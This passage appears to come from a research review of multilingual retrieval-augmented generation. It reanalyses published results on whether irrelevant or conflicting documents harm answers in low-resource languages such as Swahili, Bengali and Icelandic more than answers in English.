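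When a rate is near 0% or 100%, a few replies can change its log-odds a lot. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compares refusals in Indic languages with refusals in English using odds ratios (one group's odds divided by the other's). Each model refused only 1.5% to 2.8% of harmless prompts in English, so the ratios were large and imprecise.

The scales agree more often when both groups start with similar scores. In the RGB benchmark, ChatGPT started with almost the same score in English and Chinese, and Chinese lost more on all three scales when four of the five documents were noisy. Low-resource languages often start well behind, so a claim that noise widens the gap needs to state its scale. Ideally, researchers would publish all four raw scores so that readers can calculate the changes themselves.

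### Where the answers part

The simplest test is to add irrelevant passages to the same gold passages in several languages and compare the noise penalties. Compounding predicts a larger penalty in Swahili, while equal harm predicts a similar one. However, it is difficult to make the irrelevant passages equally hard to dismiss in every language. *Knowing When You Don't Know* suggests that a small Wikipedia yields passages that are easier to dismiss. If so, a small penalty in Swahili may reflect easier distractors rather than the model's robustness to noise.

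What the model learned in training matters more when the retrieved documents conflict. If it can recall less of this in Swahili, compounding predicts that it will repeat a false claim from a Swahili page more often than the same claim from an English page. When the conflicting documents are in different languages, a tendency to favor English also affects accuracy, raising it when the English document is right and lowering it when the Swahili one is.

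The clearest way to tell compounding from equal harm should be to find the stage at which errors arise. Giving the model the gold passage removes the search problem, and asking only for the letter of a multiple-choice option removes most of the writing problem. If a gap between languages remains, the likely causes are reading and stored knowledge, as the compounding answer predicts. Results from a whole system are harder to interpret. *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that answering without retrieval was often close to the best option in Telugu and Bengali. The documents may have been useless, or the models may have read good documents badly.

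Compounding predicts that a dangerous page will raise the rate of harmful replies more in Igbo than in English, while equal harm predicts a similar rise in both. Counting harmless replies cannot show which prediction is right unless researchers separate refusals from failures to understand.

Researchers can test the measurement answer by rescoring the same replies. They could accept correct answers in English, count abstentions differently, or switch from points to log-odds. If Swahili still scores lower each time, the choice of measure did not create the gap.

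## Whether irrelevant passages do more damage in low-resource languages

Two large experiments come close to directly testing whether noise widens the gap between high- and low-resource languages. *Knowing When You Don't Know* measures whether models notice that their passages contain no answer, and its results for one 2024 model lean towards noise doing more harm in low-resource languages. Qi and colleagues measure how far accuracy falls when distracting passages are added to one that contains the answer. Their results lean towards about equal harm across languages.

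### Noticing that the answer is missing

The dataset in *Knowing When You Don't Know*, NoMIRACL, covers 18 languages. Native speakers read the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article and wrote a question that the extract did not answer. A retriever then fetched up to ten passages from the same language's Wikipedia, and the annotators marked each one as relevant or not. The dataset has one subset of questions with at least one relevant passage and another of questions with none.

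One English question asks who won the 2022 Abel Prize, a mathematics award. The ten passages explain how a committee chooses the winner and mention Endre Szemerédi, the 2012 winner, but none names the 2022 winner, Dennis Sullivan. A careless reader could easily pick the wrong name.

The researchers gave each model a question and its passages in the original language. English instructions told it to reply either "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know". They used up to 250 questions per language from each subset and calculated two rates:

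Hallucination rate = share of questions without a relevant passage to which the model replied that an answer was present

Error rate = share of questions with a relevant passage to which the model replied "I don't know"

"Hallucination" has a narrow meaning here. The model never has to give the answer itself, so it can be counted as hallucinating even when it has invented no fact, and a correct response doesn't show that it could find Sullivan's name.

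The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do. Llama 2, Orca-2 and Aya-101 had average hallucination rates above 80%. GPT-4 averaged 35.5% and had the best balance between hallucinations and missed answers. Llama-3-8B had a lower hallucination rate, 26.8%, but missed 45.3% of the answers that were there.

Differences between languages were largest for GPT-3.5, which hallucinated on 25.2% of Swahili questions and 95.2% of Bengali ones. The researchers suggest that easier passages may partly explain the low rates in Swahili and Yoruba. For a question about the Abel Prize, a retriever can find many related paragraphs in the English Wikipedia, but in a much smaller Wikipedia it may have to return passages about something else, which may be easier to recognize as irrelevant.

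Caution is another possible reason, since Mistral-7B also missed many Swahili answers.

### Separating ability from caution

Signal detection theory distinguishes between the ability to tell two situations apart and the tendency to give one answer rather than the other.

Suppose that the passages give the model some amount of evidence that an answer is present. The amount tends to be higher when there really is an answer, but the two cases overlap. The model replies "yes" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. The distance between the averages of the two cases, written d′, measures ability. The position of the threshold, written c, measures caution:

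d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of "yes" replies when an answer is present, which equals one minus the error rate. F is the hallucination rate. The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

For Mistral-7B in English, H is 0.92 and F is 0.428. Their z values are 1.41 and −0.18, so d′ is 1.59 and c is −0.61. A d′ of zero would mean that the model was performing at chance. A negative c means a bias towards "yes", and a positive c means a bias towards "I don't know".

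| Language | Hallucination rate | Error rate | d′ (ability) | c (caution) | Accuracy if c were zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.8% | 8.0% | 1.59 | −0.61 | 79% |
| Swahili | 14.8% | 57.6% | 0.85 | 0.62 | 67% |
| Yoruba | 23.6% | 50.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 64% |
| Telugu | 74.0% | 17.6% | 0.29 | −0.79 | 56% |

The last column shows how often the model would be right if it leaned neither way and half the questions had an answer.

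Swahili has the lowest hallucination rate in the table, but Mistral-7B's ability in Swahili is only about half its ability in English. If it had its Swahili ability but used its English threshold, it would hallucinate on about 57% of questions, more than it does in English. In Telugu it replied "yes" to most questions whether or not there was an answer, so its error rate is low but it has very little ability.

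The same calculation for all 18 languages gives English the highest d′, at 1.59, followed by Spanish at 1.53. Arabic, Finnish, Chinese, Japanese, Russian, German, Korean and French come next, all above 1. Thai, Swahili, Hindi, Yoruba, Persian, Indonesian, Bengali and Telugu are below 0.9. The amount of text a language has does not fully explain this order. Indonesian has a d′ of only 0.66, although Joshi and colleagues put it in a higher class than Swahili.

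The pattern is much weaker for Llama-3-8B. Its d′ is 1.08 in English, 0.88 in Swahili, 0.76 in Yoruba and 0.72 in Telugu. That is the same order as for Mistral-7B, but German (0.88), French (0.78) and Russian (0.71) do not fit the pattern. With at most 250 questions per subset, many of these values could be off by a quarter of a point, so most of the differences may be chance. The model's caution did vary greatly between languages. In Yoruba, it missed 91.7% of the answers and hallucinated on only 1.6% of the questions without an answer.

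### What d′ cannot correct

Signal detection removes the effect of caution, but d′ still depends on how hard the passages are. If irrelevant passages are easier to reject in Swahili, Mistral-7B's Swahili d′ is higher than it would be with passages as confusing as the English ones, and the real gap in ability is larger than it appears in the table. The relevant passages could instead make the gap look larger than it is, because an English question may have several passages that contain the answer and a Swahili question only one, which is easier to overlook.

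A low d′ in Telugu may also partly reflect missing text. To fit ten passages into the input, the researchers cut each one after 375 tokens. Models tend to split words into more tokens in languages they have seen little of, so the same limit covers less text in Telugu than in English. If the cut removed the answer, "I don't know" was the correct reply, but the test counted it as an error.

The English figures for Mistral-7B are also inconsistent. In a breakdown of English replies by type, it replied "yes" to only 8.0% of the questions without an answer and missed 60.8% of the answers that were present. These rates are close to the Swahili ones in the table above and give a d′ of about 1.1. The breakdown may come from an earlier version of the model. If so, one version replied "yes" about as rarely in English as the next did in Swahili, which would make a low rate of "yes" replies a poor guide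 to how well a model knows a language.

NoMIRACL cannot be used to test whether irrelevant passages widen the gap between languages, because it has no condition with only relevant passages. Even the questions with a relevant passage usually come with irrelevant ones. Mistral-7B's lower d′ in Swahili means that it is worse at judging mixed search results in that language, but it might have been just as far behind with the relevant passage alone.

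### Changing the prompt and the training

The researchers tried three changes to Mistral-7B's prompt. One gave the model the role of an evaluator, another repeated the instructions after the passages, and the third asked for a step-by-step explanation before the verdict. On average, each change improved either the error rate or the hallucination rate and worsened the other. Repeating the instructions cut the error rate from 25.5% to 10.3% but raised the hallucination rate from 40.0% to 55.9%. Asking for an explanation lowered the hallucination rate to 30.3% but raised the error rate to 33.8%.

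The averages hide differences between languages. Each cell below gives the hallucination rate, the error rate and, in brackets, d′.

| Prompt | English | Swahili | Yoruba | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.8 / 8.0 (1.59) | 14.8 / 57.6 (0.85) | 23.6 / 50.0 (0.72) | 74.0 / 17.6 (0.29) |
| Evaluator role | 62.4 / 3.2 (1.54) | 21.2 / 47.2 (0.87) | 32.4 / 33.8 (0.87) | 72.0 / 17.6 (0.35) |
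| Repeated instructions | 50.8 / 5.2 (1.61) | 35.2 / 22.8 (1.13) | 43.6 / 21.6 (0.95) | 78.4 / 14.0 (0.29) |
| Explanation first | 34.8 / 16.8 (1.35) | 22.8 / 50.4 (0.74) | 27.2 / 48.0 (0.66) | 36.4 / 48.8 (0.38) |

Repeating the instructions made the model answer "yes" more often, but it also seems to have improved the model's discrimination in Swahili and Yoruba, where d′ rose, while in English d′ barely changed. Mistral-7B may have stopped following an English instruction after ten passages of Swahili, so the prompt's layout may have caused part of the original gap. However, the gains are small enough to be due to chance, and the gap with English remained.

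The low Swahili hallucination rate also depends on the prompt. When the model had to explain its answer first, the rate rose in Swahili but fell in English. Spanish (16.8%) and Hindi (18.0%) then had lower rates than Swahili.

Fine-tuning on NoMIRACL's development questions worked badly. It lowered Llama-3-8B's average error rate from 45.3% to 34.7% but raised its hallucination rate from 26.8% to 44.7%. Mistral-7B got worse on both measures, with its error rate rising from 25.5% to 46.1% and its hallucination rate from 40.0% to 44.3%. In Swahili, the tuned Mistral-7B replied "yes" more often to questions without an answer (35.6%) than to those with one (30.4%), so it no longer distinguished between them.

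The mix of training questions may explain some of this. In Arabic, 93% of the development questions had an answer, and the tuned Llama-3-8B replied "yes" to 83.0% of the test questions without one. In Korean, only 12% of the development questions had an answer, and the model missed 77.2% of the answers in the test. It may have learned which reply was more common in each language rather than how to read the passages. Telugu and Hindi do not fit this explanation. Most Telugu development questions had an answer, yet the tuned model missed 87.5% of the answers in the Telugu test. A developer who trains a model to abstain in several languages should probably balance questions with and without answers within each language.

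### Adding distractors to a gold passage

Qi and colleagues chose which passages the models received, so their study includes the missing clean condition. They tested four models on three datasets that together cover 48 languages. XQuAD has 1,190 questions, each available with its passage in all 12 of the dataset's languages. MKQA has open questions in 24 languages, and Global-MMLU has four-option exam questions in 42. For MKQA and Global-MMLU, the researchers searched Wikipedia separately in every language and pooled the top 30 results from each. They labelled a passage as gold if it contained the exact answer and used the rest as distractors. A passage that gives the answer in different words would therefore count as a distractor, so the measured damage may be slightly too low.

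With one gold passage and no distractors, accuracy varied much more with the language of the question than with the language of the passage. When the passage was in a different language from the question, Gemma-2-9B correctly answered 61.5% of English questions on XQuAD and 24.3% of Arabic ones. These scores ranged from 56.6% to 67.1% for English and from 20.7% to 27.6% for Arabic, depending on the language of the passage.

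Much of the gap on XQuAD comes from how answers are written and scored. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it contained the expected string. They checked 40 Spanish and Chinese answers that this rule marked wrong when the passage was in another language, and most were correct in meaning. One Chinese answer, "Aristotelian cosmology", spelled Aristotle's name differently depending on the passage's language. On Global-MMLU, where the model only had to pick a letter, Gemma scored 66.0% with a gold passage in the question's language and 66.2% with one in another language.

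For the distractor test, the models received one gold passage in a foreign language, either alone or with three distractors. In this test, Qi and colleagues also accepted correct answers in the wrong language. The table gives average accuracy across all the languages in each dataset.

| Dataset and passages | Aya-Expanse-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MKQA, no passage | 41.4 | 34.9 | 49.6 | 37.7 |
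| MKQA, gold passage only | 71.1 | 56.5 | 65.1 | 66.6 |
| MKQA, with distractors in the question's language | 47.0 | 39.4 | 53.7 | 49.6 |
| MKQA, with distractors in other languages | 47.7 | 38.9 | 56.1 | 53.8 |
| Global-MMLU, no passage | 46.6 | 37.8 | 61.1 | 51.4 |
| Global-MMLU, gold passage only | 55.0 | 45.5 | 66.2 | 57.0 |
| Global-MMLU, with distractors in the question's language | 50.8 | 41.1 | 65.1 | 54.5 |
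| Global-MMLU, with distractors in other languages | 51.4 | 42.5 | 64.8 | 54.6 |

On MKQA, distractors in the question's language lowered scores by 11 to 24 points. Aya lost about four-fifths of its gain from the gold passage. On Global-MMLU, scores fell by 1 to 4 points. A distractor is less able to suggest a wrong answer when there are only four options, and the models can already answer many of the questions without retrieved passages. More good evidence also reduces the loss. With three gold passages and one distractor in the question's language, scores on MKQA fell by only 4 to 9 points.

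In six of the eight comparisons with three distractors, those in the question's language did slightly more harm than those in other languages. The researchers also estimated how much each passage contributed to the reply. In 50 MKQA questions answered by Aya, an average of 0.94 out of three distractors contributed more than the gold passage when they were in the question's language, compared with 0.86 when they were not. That difference is too small to matter much to a developer deciding which languages to search.

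### The widening by language

An average across languages cannot show whether irrelevant passages lower scores more in Swahili than in English. Qi and colleagues give Global-MMLU scores for each language, which are enough to calculate how much the gap between languages widens, though they do not calculate it themselves.

The 42 languages can be grouped by how many of the 4,136 questions had a gold passage in that language. The 14 languages with the most such questions range from English (2,588) to Czech (1,512). The 14 with the fewest range from Bengali (1,005) to Yoruba (389) and include Telugu, Swahili, Hausa, Amharic, Nepali and Somali. The table shows each group's average score and how many points it loses when three distractors in the question's language are added to the gold passage. The last column shows the loss when the distractors are in other languages.

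| Model | Clean score, most passages | Clean score, fewest passages | Noise penalty, most passages | Noise penalty, fewest passages | Widening | Widening with foreign distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 69.2 | 30.9 | 4.26 | 4.05 | −0.21 | −1.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 29.5 | 2.96 | 1.81 | −1.15 | −2.23 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.3 | 48.4 | 1.14 | 0.95 | −0.19 | −2.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.4 | 31.4 | 2.15 | 2.89 | +0.74 | −0.86 |

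The low-resource group scores 28 to 42 points lower at baseline. Adding distractors leaves this gap in points nearly unchanged or narrows it.

The column for foreign distractors is the fairer comparison in one respect, because the foreign distractors for a given question come from nearly the same pool whatever language the question is in. Distractors in Yoruba come from the Yoruba Wikipedia and may be easier to dismiss than English ones, a problem NoMIRACL also has. With foreign distractors, the widening is negative for all four models, meaning the gap narrows.

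These results support equal harm less strongly than they appear to, because blind guessing among four options scores 25%. Three of the models average between 29% and 32% in the low-resource group even with a gold passage, so their scores have little room to fall. If only the score above 25% counts as skill, Aya loses about 10% of its skill in the high-resource group and 69% in the low-resource group, while Qwen loses 4% and 45%. A supporter of compounding could reasonably argue that distractors remove much of the limited skill these models have in low-resource languages.

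However, that calculation depends on languages where the models fail to follow the answer format. Aya's score in Telugu falls from 28.9% to 14.7% when distractors are added. If Aya had only stopped understanding the passages, it would have guessed and scored about 25%, so the lower score suggests that it often no longer returned one of the four letters properly. Telugu alone accounts for a quarter of the group's total loss.

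Gemma offers the best test because it can do the task in most of the low-resource languages. Its clean score is above 40% in ten of the 14, and in those ten it loses an average of 1.20 points, compared with 1.14 in the high-resource group. As a share of the score above guessing, the loss is still only 4% for the whole low-resource group and 2% for the high-resource group. For this model on this dataset, the harm is roughly equal in the two groups.

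Bengali is the clearest counterexample. Qwen scores 61.6% in Bengali with a gold passage, well above guessing, but only 52.4% with distractors in Bengali. It loses 9.2 points, compared with 2.2 in English, which cancels almost all of its gain from the gold passage. Gemma loses only one point in Bengali, and Llama gains one. So distractors can do much more damage in a lower-resource language, but this depends on the model.

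Results for the 14 languages in the middle of the ranking give little support to the idea that noise does the most damage in languages a model handles only passably. This group includes Hindi, Filipino, Persian and Lithuanian, but also Russian and French. On average, Aya loses 4.13 points in these languages, Gemma 1.12 and Qwen 2.33, close to the losses in the high-resource group. Llama loses 8.57 points, mainly because its scores fall sharply in Greek, Ukrainian, Serbian, Russian and Polish. In Serbian its score drops from 22.6% to 5.1%, which again suggests invalid replies.

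The biggest gap in this evidence is that Qi and colleagues do not give distractor results by language for MKQA, where distractors did far more damage. Most of MKQA's 24 languages are well resourced anyway. Khmer, the exception, shows that a gold passage may help little. A Khmer passage containing the answer raised Gemma's score on Khmer questions from 26.2% to 28.7%, while an English passage containing the answer raised its score on English questions from 65.0% to 79.8%.

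### Unsupported answers from a clean source

Models can do worse in low-resource languages even when they receive only the right document. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, gave five models a question and a Wikipedia article containing the answer word for word, with no distractors. They used a small classifier to find words in each reply that the article did not support. The table gives the share of replies with at least one unsupported piece of text.

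| Model | English | German | Danish | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 17% | 52% | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 12% | 26% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3% | 6% | 13% | 27% |
| Cogito-Qwen-32B | 1% | 6% | 9% | 18% |
| Cogito-Llama-70B | 3% | 6% | 8% | 19% |

Larger models did much better, particularly in Danish, but Icelandic stayed well behind English in every case. This is a baseline gap in one of the simplest forms of document-based answering, and the results don't show whether irrelevant passages widen it.

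Part of the gap may come from the classifier. To train it, Thoresen and Smart had GPT-5-mini rewrite correct answers to include errors of fact, date or number. On test data made the same way, the classifier labelled about 90% of tokens correctly in both Danish and German. They warn that it may raise more false alarms in lower-resource languages, where its training data is less reliable. Icelandic words may also split into more tokens, which would give the classifier more chances to flag something in a reply with the same meaning.

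*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) corrects its hallucination counts for detector errors. The researchers measured each detector's precision (the share of flagged text that really is a hallucination) and recall (the share of hallucinations that it flags), then used them to adjust the number of detections. Suppose a detector flags 100 passages of Icelandic text with a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%. About 60 of the flags are right, and these are three-quarters of the hallucinations, so the corrected count is 80. Without this correction, a difference in accuracy between two languages' detectors can be mistaken for a difference in how often models hallucinate in those languages.

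In a study of 11 open models across 30 languages, smaller models hallucinated more, as did models that cover more languages. The combination was worse than either factor alone. An operator who chooses a small model because it lists Yoruba among a hundred supported languages may therefore be making a poor choice.

### Abstention and retrieval with newer models

*More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) shows the same trade-off as the NoMIRACL experiments in a different task, which tests whether models recognize unsolvable mathematics problems in English, French and Greek. With an ordinary prompt, most models seldom abstained. Two Qwen3 models abstained on about 25% of problems, and they recognized more of the unsolvable problems and rejected fewer of the solvable ones in Greek than in English.

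The results changed when a prompt made the models aware of unsolvable problems. Gemma-4-31B and the Qwen3 models then recognized unsolvable problems about equally often in all three languages, but they wrongly rejected more solvable ones in French than in English, and more still in Greek. A test with only unsolvable problems would have missed this difference. In signal-detection terms, the models were less able to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones in French and Greek, as well as more inclined to reject problems.

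*More Capable, Less Faithful* reports that adapting a model to a language raised both correct and false abstentions in that language, and interprets this as a lower threshold for abstaining. More training in Swahili might likewise make a RAG system abstain more often without making it better at recognizing when it should. But the test problems did not include retrieved passages, so the effect of distractors could differ.

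Some researchers define a correct abstention without reference to any document. *CausalAbstain* (2025), for example, counts an abstention as correct if the model would otherwise have answered wrongly. By this rule, a model that can answer from memory should do so even when every passage is useless, whereas NoMIRACL requires it to say "I don't know". A model that is strong in English and weak in Swahili should abstain more often in Swahili under *CausalAbstain*'s rule, but equally often in both languages under NoMIRACL's if the passages are equivalent. The two kinds of test can therefore rank the same model differently without either being wrong.

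*Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task* (2025) finds that models given passages in several languages often fail both to answer correctly and to use the language of the question, especially when that language is low-resource. Translating the documents into a common language made models reply in the right language more often. Part of the damage that a mixed set of passages does to a Swahili answer may therefore come from the number of languages rather than from irrelevant content.

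Newer test sets could help separate these causes. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (2026) compares three models built for South-East Asian languages with the general-purpose Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, and instructs all five to use only the retrieved text. Adding distractors to this kind of comparison would show whether regional training makes a model harder to mislead or only more fluent.

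Prasanjith, More and colleagues (2025), in *IndicRAGSuite*, translated the same 1,000 English search queries by hand into 13 Indian languages, whereas NoMIRACL's questions differ from language to language. A researcher could also translate one set of gold passages and distractors for these queries, so that the distractors would be nearly the same in, for example, Telugu and Hindi.

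## Which document a model believes when languages disagree

Language can matter in two kinds of knowledge conflict. In the first, a retrieved page contradicts what the model learned in training, and the model might repeat a false claim more often if the page is in Swahili than if it is in English. In the second, two retrieved documents contradict each other, such as a Swahili leaflet and an English article, and their languages might affect which one the model follows.

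### False documents against stored knowledge

Models often follow a coherent false passage in English even when they can answer correctly without it. CLEAR, the test in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, extends such experiments to ten languages. It uses 898 PopQA questions whose answers are names, and 1,000 true-or-false StrategyQA questions that require some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Gemini-2.5-Pro translated the material from English, and people checked the translations.

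Six models first answered each question three times without a document. The researchers took the most common answer as the model's belief in that language. They then added one document in the same language and calculated two rates:

Stubborn rate = share of correct beliefs that survive a document supporting a wrong answer

Persuasion rate = share of wrong beliefs that the model corrects when a document supports the right answer

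Despite the names, a high value is good on both. The table gives averages over the six models, in percent.

| Language | PopQA, right without a document | PopQA, stubborn rate | PopQA, persuasion rate | StrategyQA, stubborn rate | StrategyQA, persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 47 | 13.7 | 81.3 | 30.7 | 86.3 |
| German | 44 | 13.4 | 81.0 | 30.3 | 86.8 |
| French | 43 | 12.8 | 80.5 | 29.9 | 86.5 |
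| Chinese | 28 | 16.4 | 83.0 | 28.3 | 85.7 |
| Japanese | 28 | 15.3 | 82.4 | 26.0 | 87.6 |
| Turkish | 36 | 13.2 | 81.5 | 25.1 | 86.8 |
| Afrikaans | 39 | 10.7 | 83.2 | 29.7 | 85.7 |
| Bengali | 21 | 12.4 | 78.5 | 25.9 | 85.5 |
| Icelandic | 31 | 14.3 | 79.3 | 30.5 | 82.5 |
| Swahili | 31 | 11.1 | 77.7 | 28.2 | 81.1 |

On PopQA, models given a false document kept only 13.4% of their correct beliefs on average, from 10.7% in Afrikaans to 16.4% in Chinese. On StrategyQA, they kept 28.4%. The prompt told the models to answer from the document, so some of this effect comes from following instructions. The models' reasoning modes were also switched off, and they might have caught more of the errors with reasoning on.

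The stubborn rate covers only questions that a model could already answer, and these differ between languages. Models could answer few of the PopQA questions in Chinese, and those may have been about the most famous people and places, which would make the models' answers harder to change. That could explain the high Chinese rate, but Bengali doesn't fit, because models could answer even fewer questions in Bengali and abandoned their answers more often than in Chinese.

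### When it helps to be easily persuaded

A model that gives way easily will accept the health ministry's new dosage and also the misprint in an old leaflet. Whether this helps depends on how many of the documents are right:

Accuracy = t × [k + (1 − k) × P] + (1 − t) × k × S

Here t is the share of documents that support the right answer (the rest support a wrong one), k is the share of questions the model can answer without a document, P is the persuasion rate, and S is the stubborn rate. The formula assumes that a model never drops a right answer that the document confirms, and never reaches the right answer from a false document if it didn't already know it.

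Based on each model's PopQA figures, average accuracy is about 90% in English and 84% in Swahili if every document is right, and about 6% and 3% if every document is false. Accuracy therefore falls by 84 points in English and 81 in Swahili, so the gap between the languages narrows by about 3 points. In log-odds, the drop is about 5 in both languages.

Scores therefore fall by roughly eight points in either language for every additional tenth of the documents that is false. The models' stored knowledge is considerably greater in English, but this protects English speakers very little, because a false document overrides most of it. On questions like these, how often a user's search returns false documents should matter much more than how the model treats any one of them.

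### Resources for reasoning, similarity for facts?

The researchers conclude that when documents in different languages conflict, which one a model believes depends on the amount of text in each language for reasoning questions, and on the similarity between the languages for factual questions. The averages only weakly support the claim about reasoning questions. English and German are above 30% on StrategyQA, and models gave way more easily in Turkish and Bengali. But Icelandic is level with English despite having much less text, and Japanese is level with Bengali despite having much more.

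Much of this disorder comes from two odd results that look more like guessing than conviction. On a true-or-false question, a model that cannot follow the document may guess, and it will then keep about half of its correct beliefs by chance. Llama-3.1-8B kept 47.2% of its correct beliefs in Icelandic, against 26.1% in English, but it corrected only 61.5% of its wrong ones. Aya-Expanse-8B was similar in Swahili, where it kept 31.9% of its correct beliefs and corrected 66.5% of its wrong ones.

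Averaged over only the other four models, the stubborn rates fall into a neater order: English 36.5%, German 36.0%, French 35.6%, Chinese 34.9%, Japanese 32.6%, Afrikaans 32.1%, Bengali 30.1%, Turkish 28.7%, Icelandic 28.4% and Swahili 28.2%. Apart from Turkish, this order is close to what the researchers' claim predicts. All four models kept more correct beliefs in English than in Swahili, with gaps from 3 points (Gemini-2.5-Flash) to 18 points (Qwen3-80B). Dropping models after seeing the results can produce a misleading pattern, so this finding is not firm, but it is a reason to repeat the test with stronger models.

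It is also unclear how many of the models' "beliefs" were more than guesses. Without documents, Qwen3-8B answered 48.0% of the Swahili true-or-false questions correctly, which is no better than chance. Many of its correct answers must therefore have been lucky guesses, which are easy to overturn. Such weak knowledge is still consistent with the compounding answer.

The persuasion rates support the claim about facts less well. According to the researchers, Swahili, Icelandic and Afrikaans correct errors best on PopQA because they share the Latin alphabet with most of the names in the questions. But Swahili has the lowest persuasion rate on PopQA and Icelandic the third lowest, while Chinese and Japanese, which don't use the Latin alphabet, are near the top with Afrikaans.

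Part of the argument rests on subtracting each language's StrategyQA persuasion rate from its PopQA rate. Swahili does better than English on that measure (−3.4 points against −5.0), but only because its StrategyQA rate is so low. The researchers also call Bengali lower-resource in one passage and high-resource in another, and the claim about resources depends on which label is right. The same-language results do not show that similarity matters, though it may still matter when the document and the question are in different languages, which the researchers tested separately.

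### Two contradictory sentences in the news

When two documents disagree, a careful assistant would report both answers. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, tested whether 12 models do this. They hid two contradictory sentences in collections of up to 34 news articles. One might say that John Delcroft was the original lead vocalist of Cinderfax, an invented band, and the other that it was John Ashwren. Each sentence and the article around it were in one of two languages, chosen from English, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. The models had to name the singer.

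In 2,385 of 2,400 tests with the longest texts (about 25,000 words), GPT-5.2 gave one name without mentioning the other. With texts of about 1,000 words, it did so every time. It also gave a single name in 582 of 600 tests with long texts in one language, so mixing languages was not the cause.

GPT-5.2 didn't mention the disagreement partly because the prompt asked for "only the full name". When Östling and Kurfalı removed that instruction, it gave both names in 1,113 of 3,000 tests with short texts. They also ran the reasoning models at the lowest effort. In other research they cite, the best models found about 60% of planted contradictions when told to look for them, but most people don't ask an assistant to check its sources against each other.

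To see whether language influenced the choice, Östling and Kurfalı ran each test twice, the second time swapping the languages of the two sentences and the articles around them. If a model answers Delcroft both times, its choice depended on something other than language, perhaps the name itself or its position. If it switches from Delcroft to Ashwren after the swap, it has chosen the sentence in the same language both times.

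They conclude that language decided at most about 10% of cases, but their design implies a much larger share. They divide the number of switches for each pair of languages by 1,200 comparisons, which is the total for all ten pairs, although each pair has only 120. For English and Russian, GPT-5-mini followed the language in 97 of those 120 comparisons. Over all ten pairs, language decided about 54% of comparisons for GPT-5.2, and between 10% and 53% for the other models with the longest texts.

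GPT-5.2 strongly favoured English. In comparisons decided by language, it chose the English document 273 times and the other document 29 times. GPT-5-nano, from the same company, preferred both Chinese and Turkish to English. Russian did badly with nearly every model, although the models could generally find a Russian sentence when nothing contradicted it. Östling and Kurfalı point out that the amount of training text can hardly explain a preference for Turkish over English, and that script can't explain why Chinese does well and Russian badly.

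None of the five languages is low-resource. Joshi and colleagues put Russian in their second-highest resource class, so its poor results are weak evidence of what would happen with Swahili.

### The pull of the question's language

The language of the question also affects which sentence the model chooses. When Östling and Kurfalı asked GPT-5.2 in Russian, it chose the Russian sentence in 67% of the comparisons that involved Russian and in which language determined the choice. When they asked in other languages, it chose the Russian sentence in 9% to 20% of them.

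Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, studied this effect with real Wikipedia articles. They looked for facts that editors had added to the French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali edition but that were missing from the English article on the same subject. These facts yielded about 12,000 questions, each in both English and the language of the source. For each of the eight models, they kept only facts from after its training data ended and only questions it could not answer without documents, so its stored knowledge should have had little effect on its answers.

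Each model received both articles and answered the question once in each language. In one condition, the English article lacked the fact. In the other, Ki and colleagues had a language model insert a false version of it. For example, the Japanese article says that Shintaro Tsuji, founder of the company behind Hello Kitty, gave an interview to TV Tokyo, while the altered English article says Nippon TV.

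When the English article lacked the fact, the five closed models usually found it in the other article, whichever language the question was in. The three small open models found it 12 to 18 points less often when the question was in English than when it was not. When the articles contradicted each other, this gap grew to an average of 55.7 points across all eight models. The table shows how often the models gave the true fact, which was always in the non-English article.

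| Language of the true article | Question in that language | Question in English | Gap in answers | Gap in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 65.4% | 21.9% | 43.5 | 12.6 |
| Chinese | 82.8% | 18.1% | 64.7 | 17.8 |
| Japanese | 78.4% | 20.6% | 57.8 | 25.8 |
| Korean | 78.2% | 22.9% | 55.3 | 23.5 |
| Bengali | 77.0% | 20.0% | 57.0 | 28.0 |

Bengali is the only language here that Ki and colleagues class as low-resource, and its gap in answers is close to the average. The last column shows how much more probability three open models gave to the true answer, as worded in the source language, when the question was in that language too. This gap, however, is more than twice as large in Bengali as in French, which Ki and colleagues take as a sign that the preference is stronger in lower-resource languages.

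But the models gave Bengali answers a higher probability to begin with. When the question switches to English, Llama-3.1-8B's probability falls from 69.2% to 40.6% for Bengali answers and from 25.9% to 10.8% for French ones, which is a larger proportional drop in French. For the other two models, the proportional drops are nearly the same in both languages. Bengali probabilities may start higher because models split Bengali words into many tokens and can easily predict the later ones. Whatever the cause, the probabilities are poor evidence that Bengali speakers face a stronger bias.

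In the main test, the preference helped people who asked in Bengali, because the Bengali article was right. Ki and colleagues therefore reversed the roles, putting the true fact in the English article and the false one in the other. The models then gave the true fact for about 77% of questions in English and 23% of questions in the other languages. In the original set-up, they had given the true fact for about 21% of English questions. So a false article in the language of the question misled the models about equally often whether that language was English or another one. This fits the equal-harm answer, although the reversed results are averages over all five languages and the result for Bengali alone could differ.

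The prompt may have made the preference look stronger than it would be in ordinary use. Models had to answer in one sentence and cite the most relevant document, which made it hard to report a disagreement between documents. The preference persisted in a more realistic test, in which the models also received four pages from a web search. GPT-5.5 gave the true fact for 84.9% of questions in the source language and 16.8% in English.

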